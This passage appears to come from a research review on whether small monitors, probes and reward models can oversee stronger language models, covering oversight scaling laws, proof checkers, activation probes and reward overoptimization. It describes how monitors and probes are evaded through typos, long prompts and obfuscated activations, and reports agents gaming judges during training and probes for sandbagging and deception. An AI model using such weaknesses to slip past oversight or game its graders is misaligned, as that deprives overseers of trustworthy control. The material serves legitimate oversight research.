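The comparison between NeMo and GPT-4 is better evidence about capability, because NeMo was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The two caught nearly the same share of plain harmful requests, but NeMo flagged 18.9% of harmless ones and GPT-4 flagged 1.5%. NeMo's rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way. If the difference is real, the weaker model's main fault was raising more false alarms. BELLS used a fixed set of prompts, so it did not test the monitors against adaptive attacks.

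Mariaccia and colleagues also found that general models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. Because a model does not always refuse requests it can classify as harmful, a monitor can be useful without understanding more than the model it checks.

### How far a monitor can fall behind

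Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in capability. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker, and gave each model separate scores for the two roles. The scores use the Elo system from chess, so that

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the guard's score and H is the attacker's. With equal scores the guard wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind it wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points behind it wins 9%.

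These scores measure skill at one game. As a measure of general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill E depends on general capability g in three stages:

- E = E₁ if g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂, so each further point of general capability adds α points of skill.
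- E = E₂ if g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

They first tested this on a simple counting game, where scores roughly followed the three stages. In the four oversight games, the slopes for guards and attackers differed greatly. The table shows how each role's skill changed as general capability rose, and the estimated success of oversight when the attacker's general capability is 400 points above the guard's.

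| Game | The guard's task | Attacker's skill | Guard's skill | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer among them | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden behaviour in a program | Rises | Rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

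The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing, although it makes debate look much safer than the other games.

Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates by extending the fitted lines, assuming that skill never levels off, rather than measuring them directly. The estimate for Backdoor Code is far from the game results, in which even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest guards. More capable attackers did better in that game because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at getting working backdoors past the guard. The Backdoor Code result is therefore weak evidence that a capable model can outwit a less capable auditor.

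The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose guards score 200 points higher than equally capable attackers, and a point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. An attacker 500 points more capable than the guard then has a 300-point advantage, and the guard wins 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each check has a 43% chance of success, so both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, the figure falls to 16%, since every added check can also fail. Chains help much more when guards have a larger built-in advantage.

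In Debate and Wargames, attackers hardly improved with general capability, so the guard's chances depended mainly on its own capability. This suggests that a monitor may need to reach some absolute level of capability, whatever the capability gap between it and the model it checks. A researcher who works on debate reported something similar in a forum comment. Weaker judges seldom seriously considered that a debater might be lying, and often believed the dishonest one despite clear evidence. The problem mostly went away with a more capable judge. The researcher gave no figures and had not tried much to fix the problem by fine-tuning the weaker judge.

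Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has likewise called model capability a key bottleneck for debate, and possibly the only one. Help from a stronger model can make up for some of what a judge lacks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a critic's comments on another model's answers to coding and logic problems improved the weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings.

If such a threshold exists, low capacity makes a monitor easier to fool, contrary to the argument from incomprehension, because a monitor too weak to understand deception may also be too weak to suspect it.

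### Why a proof checker can be small

Proof checkers are the best evidence that a checker can work without matching the capability of what it checks. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Its kernel, the part that verifies the proofs, is a program of a few thousand lines with no trained parameters. It reliably checks proofs whose writers know far more mathematics than its code contains.

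The author first writes the theorem as an exact formal statement. Automated tools then help turn the author's proof into a complete chain of elementary steps. These tools can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks their output. It accepts the proof only if every step obeys a fixed set of logical rules and the whole establishes the stated theorem.

This works because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The prover has to supply whatever insight the proof requires, which leaves the checker only routine work. For example, to show that 8,051 is not prime, a prover has to search for two factors, but a checker that receives 83 and 97 only has to multiply them.

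The kernel also rejects any proof containing a step it cannot match to a rule, whereas a typical misuse monitor passes whatever it does not recognize as harmful. A capable author cannot use comments to argue for accepting a gap, because Lean discards them before the kernel runs. Apart from exploiting bugs, the only way to get a proof accepted is to write a correct one. The kernel therefore satisfies the second premise of the argument for small monitors almost perfectly.

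The kernel does not satisfy the first premise, because the function it computes is not simple even though its code is short. A few rules can combine into an endless variety of proofs, and a long proof can take a great deal of computation to check. The kernel's robustness comes from its exact rules and the work the prover has to do. The short code also helps, because people can inspect all of it and write independent versions that can check the same proofs.

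Proof checking can still fail in several ways. Developers have found bugs in the kernels of proof checkers that allowed proofs of false statements. An author can add the desired conclusion as an assumption, or fill a gap with a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. Lean can list every assumption that a theorem depends on, but somebody has to read the list.

The most serious problem is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A familiar-looking formula can also have an unexpected meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural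 numbers. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but never applies to anything. The kernel cannot detect any of these mistakes because it has no access to the author's intentions.

A small checker can therefore be enough if the property is fully specified and the checker's input contains everything relevant to it. Outside mathematics, a company might allow an AI agent to pay only the accounts on a fixed list. A few lines of code can enforce this rule however capable the agent is, as long as every payment goes through them. If the agent finds another way to send money, the payment won't pass through the checker. The checker will also fail to stop a payment to a thief whose account is on the list, because the rule doesn't cover that case.

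Monitors that read a model's reasoning meet this condition only in part. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger OpenAI model for cheating on programming tasks by reading the reasoning the stronger model wrote before acting. The weaker model could follow the written steps, as it could with a proof. But a model need not write down every step of its reasoning, and "cheating" has no exact definition that a program could check.

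Checking text for harm is even less like checking a proof, because nobody has a complete formal definition of what counts as help with building a weapon. Shah generally favours formal verification but doubts that it can deal with AI systems capable of manipulating people. He asks how anyone would write a specification that rules out exploiting human psychology.

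## Linear probes on a model's activations

A linear probe can use the large model's understanding to make up for lacking its own. How easily an attacker can fool the probe then depends on what the activations contain, which part of them the probe has learned to use, and how much the attacker can change the activations through word choice.

### How a probe turns a text into a verdict

Each layer of a language model produces one list of activations per token. To train a probe, a developer runs the model on labelled texts, stores the activations from one or more layers and fits the probe's weights to them. This doesn't change the language model's parameters.

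A text of n tokens yields n lists of activations, and the probe has to reduce them to a single score. The simplest design averages the scores of the tokens:

z = (w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·aₙ)/n + b

The weighted sum is linear, so averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result. The developer therefore needs to store only one list per text.

The weakness of an average is that a long text can drown a short harmful passage. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a text of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a text of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.975, so the request passes. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on averages but used a moving average when running them:

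Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the text's final score is the highest value of E. They set α to 0.5, so the latest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. If the 50 harmful tokens are consecutive, E reaches almost 4 in both texts. The drawback is that a long harmless text is more likely to contain a few neighbouring tokens that score high by accident.

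Training a probe to monitor a reply as the model writes it is also difficult because the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same sentences, and ordinary training then pushes the probe towards giving that shared opening a 50% probability of harm. In the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the training error at each position in proportion to e raised to the power of the probe's score there. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, the passages that look harmful get most of the weight and the opening gets almost none. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalizes any confident flag. They also averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token could not determine the result. Each change reduced the number of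 successful attacks, and the combination reduced it most. Neither change adds a weight to the probe, so a good deal of a probe's quality does not depend on its capacity.

### What an attacker can reach

A probe has few weights, but a user's text passes through the whole large network before it gets to the probe. An attacker can therefore change the activations only in ways that some text can produce, which excludes some of the changes that the dual-norm formula allows.

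This restriction could protect the probe if every wording that keeps the harm also keeps the activations on the harmful side of the boundary. But the weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, and small edits to a text can move activations a long way. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of one ordinary typing error in three open models with different origins. At the mistyped token, the list of activations kept roughly the same length but turned by an average of 43° to 56°. A turn of 50° moves a list of length R by 2R sin(25°), or about 0.85R.

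The disturbance falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token of a message is exposed mainly to changes near the end. At that position, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average, and changing only the final punctuation mark rotated a prompt's activations by up to 26.4°. A rotation changes the probe's score only if part of it lies along the probe's weights, so even a large one may not change the classification. But an attacker can clearly move the activations more than the size of the edit suggests.

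### Results on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues report the best result for a single probe, a weapons probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded attacks, all from people whose exchanges were not in the training data, and about 1.4% got past it. At the same refusal rate on ordinary chat, the probe beat a separate classifier built on an extra-small internal model and almost matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size of the internal model. The attacks' true success rate may be somewhat higher, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point in the reply.

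The probe had by far the fewest trained parameters of the three monitors, but its inputs came from Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to a larger class of Anthropic model than Haiku. If we count the model that produced those inputs as part of the monitor, the extra-small classifier was the smallest of the three, and it did worst. Probes on fewer layers also let more attacks through than the probe on all layers. They had fewer weights and less information, so we can't tell which loss mattered, but the comparison gives no evidence that shrinking a probe makes it harder to fool.

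The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues separates the two kinds of size a little better. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and compared them at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The moving-average probe's performance fell between that of two separate classifiers, which used 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model. The plain-average probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

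They also retrained the last layers of a copy of the protected model as a classifier. Retraining one layer came close to retraining the whole model and matched a separate classifier with 25% of its inference compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. So with the large network in place, the number of trained parameters made little difference. These monitors also did better on new attacks than their errors on familiar data predicted, which the study attributes to the larger model underneath. The separate classifiers might have done better with longer training, so the exact sizes at which they match a probe are uncertain.

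All of these attacks were static, so stopping 98.6% of them does not show how a probe would fare against an adaptive attacker. The 2025 study used prompts from attackers who had worked against other models, without knowledge of the probes or access to them, and it did not test adaptive attacks. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) defeated probes by optimizing attacks directly against them, though this somewhat lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

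### What AUROC measures and what it hides

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows the share of harmful texts that a monitor catches at each false alarm rate. If three harmful texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1, the harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A "point" of AUROC usually means 0.01.

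AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor in use has one threshold. In the example, a threshold that passes all three harmless texts catches only two of the harmful ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 models and on three unfamiliar benchmarks, and 100 examples of each kind were enough to fit it. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information needed to tell the two apart. AUROC alone is not a reliable guide, however. In the same paper, a deployed classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate.

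Ordinary typing errors show the same gap. David and colleagues used 29 public datasets to train a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. They then added common typing errors to each test message, affecting a little over three characters on average. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Nobody had searched for errors that would fool the probe, and Llama still understood the requests. A language model compared replies to clean and mistyped prompts, including some with far heavier errors, and judged that the intended request had survived in 94.6% of cases.

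The threshold can also go wrong when the users' texts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated public version without changing the probe or its threshold. In a first group of nine tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, which used other kinds of update and a different input format, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

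Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target without new labels. But the monitor as a whole still became a different classifier, even though the probe's weights had not changed.

### Long prompts, new datasets and missing words

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts far longer than any in their training data. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The harmful ones contained a request for help with a cyberattack within similar text. The table compares linear probes with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and with two language models instructed to classify the prompt.

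| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
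| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe with a plain average failed almost completely, as expected, because averaging dilutes the signal from an attack. The probe with a moving average caught nearly every attack but raised far too many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Both probes have the same number of weights, so capacity cannot explain why they failed in opposite ways. Larger monitors can also miss attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did with more than half of the long ones.

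Probes can also fail on inputs of ordinary length when the data come from a new source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last token's activations in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to separate one collection of harmful requests from one of harmless requests, and was at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. On two other collections of harmful requests, the classifiers caught between 0% and 43%, and using larger models did not help. They still passed most harmless requests from a new source, so an operator watching for false alarms would have seen little wrong.

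Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original pattern, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The classifiers had mostly learned how requests in the harmful collections were worded. A simple count of words and short phrases, without a language model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections, so the classifiers could do well on the training data without learning more than that.

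Several studies test this dependence by removing text that reveals the misbehaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The text that produces the activations often reveals the behaviour, for example through an instruction in the system prompt or a mention in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

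The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51, almost chance, for sandbagging. This matters most for using probes to detect models that hide their intentions, because such models have no reason to write them down.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe that had only lost its information would fall to 0.5. A value near 0.1 means that malicious requests almost always scored lower than harmless ones, so part of the fall may come from how the removal altered the texts. The fall is still hard to reconcile with a probe that detects intent. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found something similar in probes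 that supposedly show whether a model knows it is being tested. These probes responded overwhelmingly to the layout typical of benchmarks and did not generalize to free-form prompts.

Reliance on words causes false alarms as well as misses. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that monitor text as it arrives often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms, because under their scoring rules a few high-scoring tokens can determine the result. The paper proposes a training objective that rewards consistent evidence from several parts of the text. Reliance on words may also explain why the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

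### Whether richer probes do better

If linearity were the main problem, a more flexible classifier on the same activations should do much better. One natural extension adds products of activations to the weighted sum. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built polynomial probes of this kind. For an averaged list of activations a, their score is

z = b + w·a + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·a)ᵏ

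where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each added term takes another weighted sum of the activations, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by a learned coefficient λ. The squared terms let the probe respond to pairs of activations, so that two may count as evidence of harm only when they occur together. Without the added terms the formula is an ordinary linear probe. With all of them it has roughly 257 times as many weights.

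The probes learned to recognize harmful prompts from a dataset of about 87,000 examples, many of them adversarially written. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on the validation examples held out from the training data and on the separate test set.

| Model supplying the activations | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
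| Qwen3, 30 billion | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

On the test set, the richer probe gained between almost nothing and 1.4 points. Both kinds of probe lost 9 to 13 points between validation and test, many times the difference between them. These are averages, and Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% on particular categories of harm with some models. Still, a 257-fold increase in weights did little to reduce the drop on less familiar data.

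The Gemini probes improved much more, but mainly because they combined tokens differently. An attention probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, giving a list yⱼ, and then computes

z = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

The learned weights v score each token, and the learned weights q determine how much that score counts. This weighting helps in a text of moderate length but can still fail in a very long one. If a request has 50 tokens, each weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary token, it still gets less than 5% of the total weight in a text with a million ordinary tokens. The sliding-window version computes the same kind of weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so text outside that stretch cannot lower the score.

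Kramár and colleagues compared monitors across all their tests using one weighted error rate that combined misses and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary prompts counting most. The error rate was 6.2% for the linear probe with a plain average, 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the sliding-window version, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these had an error rate of 2.5%. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, and choosing the best run typically lowered the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so lucky training runs do not explain these differences.

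No design was best at everything. On a set of known jailbreaks, the linear probe missed 70% of attacks with a plain average but only 3% with a moving average, close to the 2.4% missed by the richer attention probe. When a language model had worked the harmful request into a story, the sliding-window probe missed 42%, only slightly better than the plain linear probe's 48%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A better rule for combining tokens solves the problem of length and some others, but it does not make a probe as good as the language model at recognizing disguised requests.

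*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations and found that attention brought no benefit on a new dataset. On familiar data, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and an averaged linear probe had 0.993. On the new dataset, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the linear probe scored slightly higher than the attention probe, at 0.774 against 0.755. The two probes that read only the last token scored lowest, at about 0.69.

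### Linearity, training data and the choice of activations

Two experiments tested whether probes fail because they are linear by giving a nonlinear classifier the same activations. In the typing-error study, David and colleagues replaced the linear probe at the last token with a small neural network, which lost 12.5 points of detection compared with the linear probe's 12.0. Wang and colleagues tried a network with 100 hidden units on the requests that GPT-4o had made harmless, and both it and the linear classifiers had accuracies of 23% to 30%. The network did somewhat better when the requests had new wording (90% against 83%). Linearity therefore explains at most a small part of these failures.

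In theory, a more flexible probe should also help little in the hardest cases. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose misbehaviour depends on a trigger so complex that no efficient procedure can tell it from chance. A nonlinear probe can memorize every training example, but no probe can learn to predict the trigger on new inputs from a feasible number of examples. This trigger resembles Nakkiran's hard function, and the same reservation applies because real triggers may be far simpler. According to the paper, a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails if the trigger is simpler.

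Changing the training data has had much larger effects. Training on long prompts cut the Gemini attention probe's misses from 88% to 1.3%, although it multiplied the cost of training by 22. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for detecting lies by language models had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but that it collapsed when the data changed. Adding more varied writing styles to the training data made detection nearly perfect again, so the paper attributes the collapse to narrow data rather than the probe's design. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions given to the model when a deception probe's training data is collected explain 70% of the probe's performance.

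Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, because their training sets contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by learning the phrasing. Broader training data only partly solve this problem. David and colleagues used 29 datasets, and when they left one out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the probe's design. Attackers will also look for styles and lengths that the developer did not think to add to the training data.

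The choice of activations matters too, because the large model may not have computed the answer at the point where the probe reads them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on the same kinds of requests that the classifiers on their activations had missed. Asking makes the model compute a verdict, whereas a probe can use only what the model computed anyway.

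Letting the model process a little more text can help. David and colleagues appended a fixed passage of about 30 tokens, hidden from the user, after the user's message and trained the probe on the model's activations at the end of that passage. When messages contained typing errors, this probe caught 98.7% of the malicious ones, compared with 85.4% for the original probe and 93.8% for one trained on messages with errors. The number of weights stayed the same. The improvement came from a few more steps of the large network, which spread out the disturbance from the errors before the probe was applied.

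Averaging over the whole message limited probes' losses to 0.5 points when there were a few errors near the end. It was less reliable when every second word contained an error. In that case, a small network with a plain average over all tokens lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the linear probe at the last token and 3.8 for an attention probe. An attacker can choose either pattern, so a developer has to judge each probe by the pattern that causes the larger loss.

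Probes can also pick up more than surface cues from a model's activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. A probe on Llama 3.1 got every part of the answer right for 60% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used word counts, short phrases or sentence embeddings. The probe had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so the misleading wording still reduced its accuracy by about a third.

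The same activations thus appear to contain both useful and misleading information, and a probe learns whichever its training rewards. Representing the activations differently can change what it learns. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares activations with those of a fixed set of reference examples and trains the probe on the comparisons. This raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, but AUROC stayed at 0.78 between two datasets of harmful content.

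*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* splits a model's activations into separate directions and finds that deception probes rely heavily on directions that reflect surface features of their training data, although other directions carry over to new situations. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judged whether the contrast would transfer. A probe restricted to the best-rated directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the ideal directions on one new test, and 25% on another.

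A probe limited to fewer directions has lower capacity because it can represent fewer functions. In this case, lower capacity made the monitor more reliable on unfamiliar data because a much larger model had selected which directions to keep. Removing the same number at random would have reduced the probe's capacity just as much, but there would be no reason to expect the same gain.

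## Small monitors as targets of training

Most of the monitors discussed so far aren't used to change the model they watch, so their errors matter only when a misleading input comes up by chance or somebody looks for one. A developer who trains or selects a model using a monitor's verdicts unintentionally starts a search for such inputs.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a bad one that the monitor scores above every good one. If the monitor only observes, it will make this mistake on 0.1% of answers. If a developer instead generates 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, they will keep a bad one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the answering model to give high-scoring answers more often.

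*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents, describes a language model judge that was fooled without an attacker. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its outputs. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong results. Zhao and colleagues discovered in the same way that their judge could be fooled by empty answers.

Training doesn't exploit every error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that adds the same constant to every score. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. In experiments reported in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models exploited verifiers that were too lenient, while errors that preserved the ranking were harmless. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts studies in which training tolerated random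 errors in up to 20% of verdicts with studies in which training amplified systematic errors. A random error favours a different kind of answer each time, but a systematic error keeps favouring the same kind, which the model can learn to produce. Two monitors with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand training.

### How the monitor's size changes the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of this effect. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Asking people to rate answers throughout training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,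 on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

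best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the average gold score over the original model. The coefficient α sets how fast optimization improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so a developer who sees only the proxy's score will not notice the decline.

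The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and under reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for all sizes. The gold score therefore peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value with a larger proxy. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β as greater robustness. They also tried two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but these predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance.

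For example, suppose α is 1 for two proxies, and β is 0.25 for the smaller and 0.20 for the larger. These values are illustrative. The table shows the gain in gold score, in standard deviations.

| Answers generated (n) | d | Gain with smaller proxy | Gain with larger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
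| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The smaller proxy is most useful at about 147 answers and the larger one at about 1,400. Generating more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. More training data also reduced the problem, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

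The size of the model being trained mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is encouraging for small monitors of large models, but the comparison covered only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

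### Later tests of the effect of size

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, confirm that larger judges help. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories, then used these judges to train 4-billion-parameter models to write stories. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones led to better stories, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Size helped less consistently among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict.

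At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but training with the verdict-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the gold judge's rating of the writer peaked at 803 under the reasoning judge and fell to 501 by step 460, whereas it peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap. Still, a monitor's accuracy on stored examples appears to be a poor guide to how well it will work when a model is trained against it.

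The amount of training data also limits what a larger monitor can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons available to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. The limit grows very slowly with data. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

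The formula does not include the number of parameters. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the peak gain followed the same functional form in M at each proxy size. But the theory assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the others. A large pretrained monitor can generalize from the answers it has seen, which is one way size may still help.

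Size also doesn't reliably predict how hard a model is to fool across model families. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and the other written to exploit reward models. The largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared verifiers by accuracy instead. A verifier decided which items on a checklist each answer satisfied, and the model in training earned a reward for those items. On medical questions, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with three stronger judges on 83% of items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

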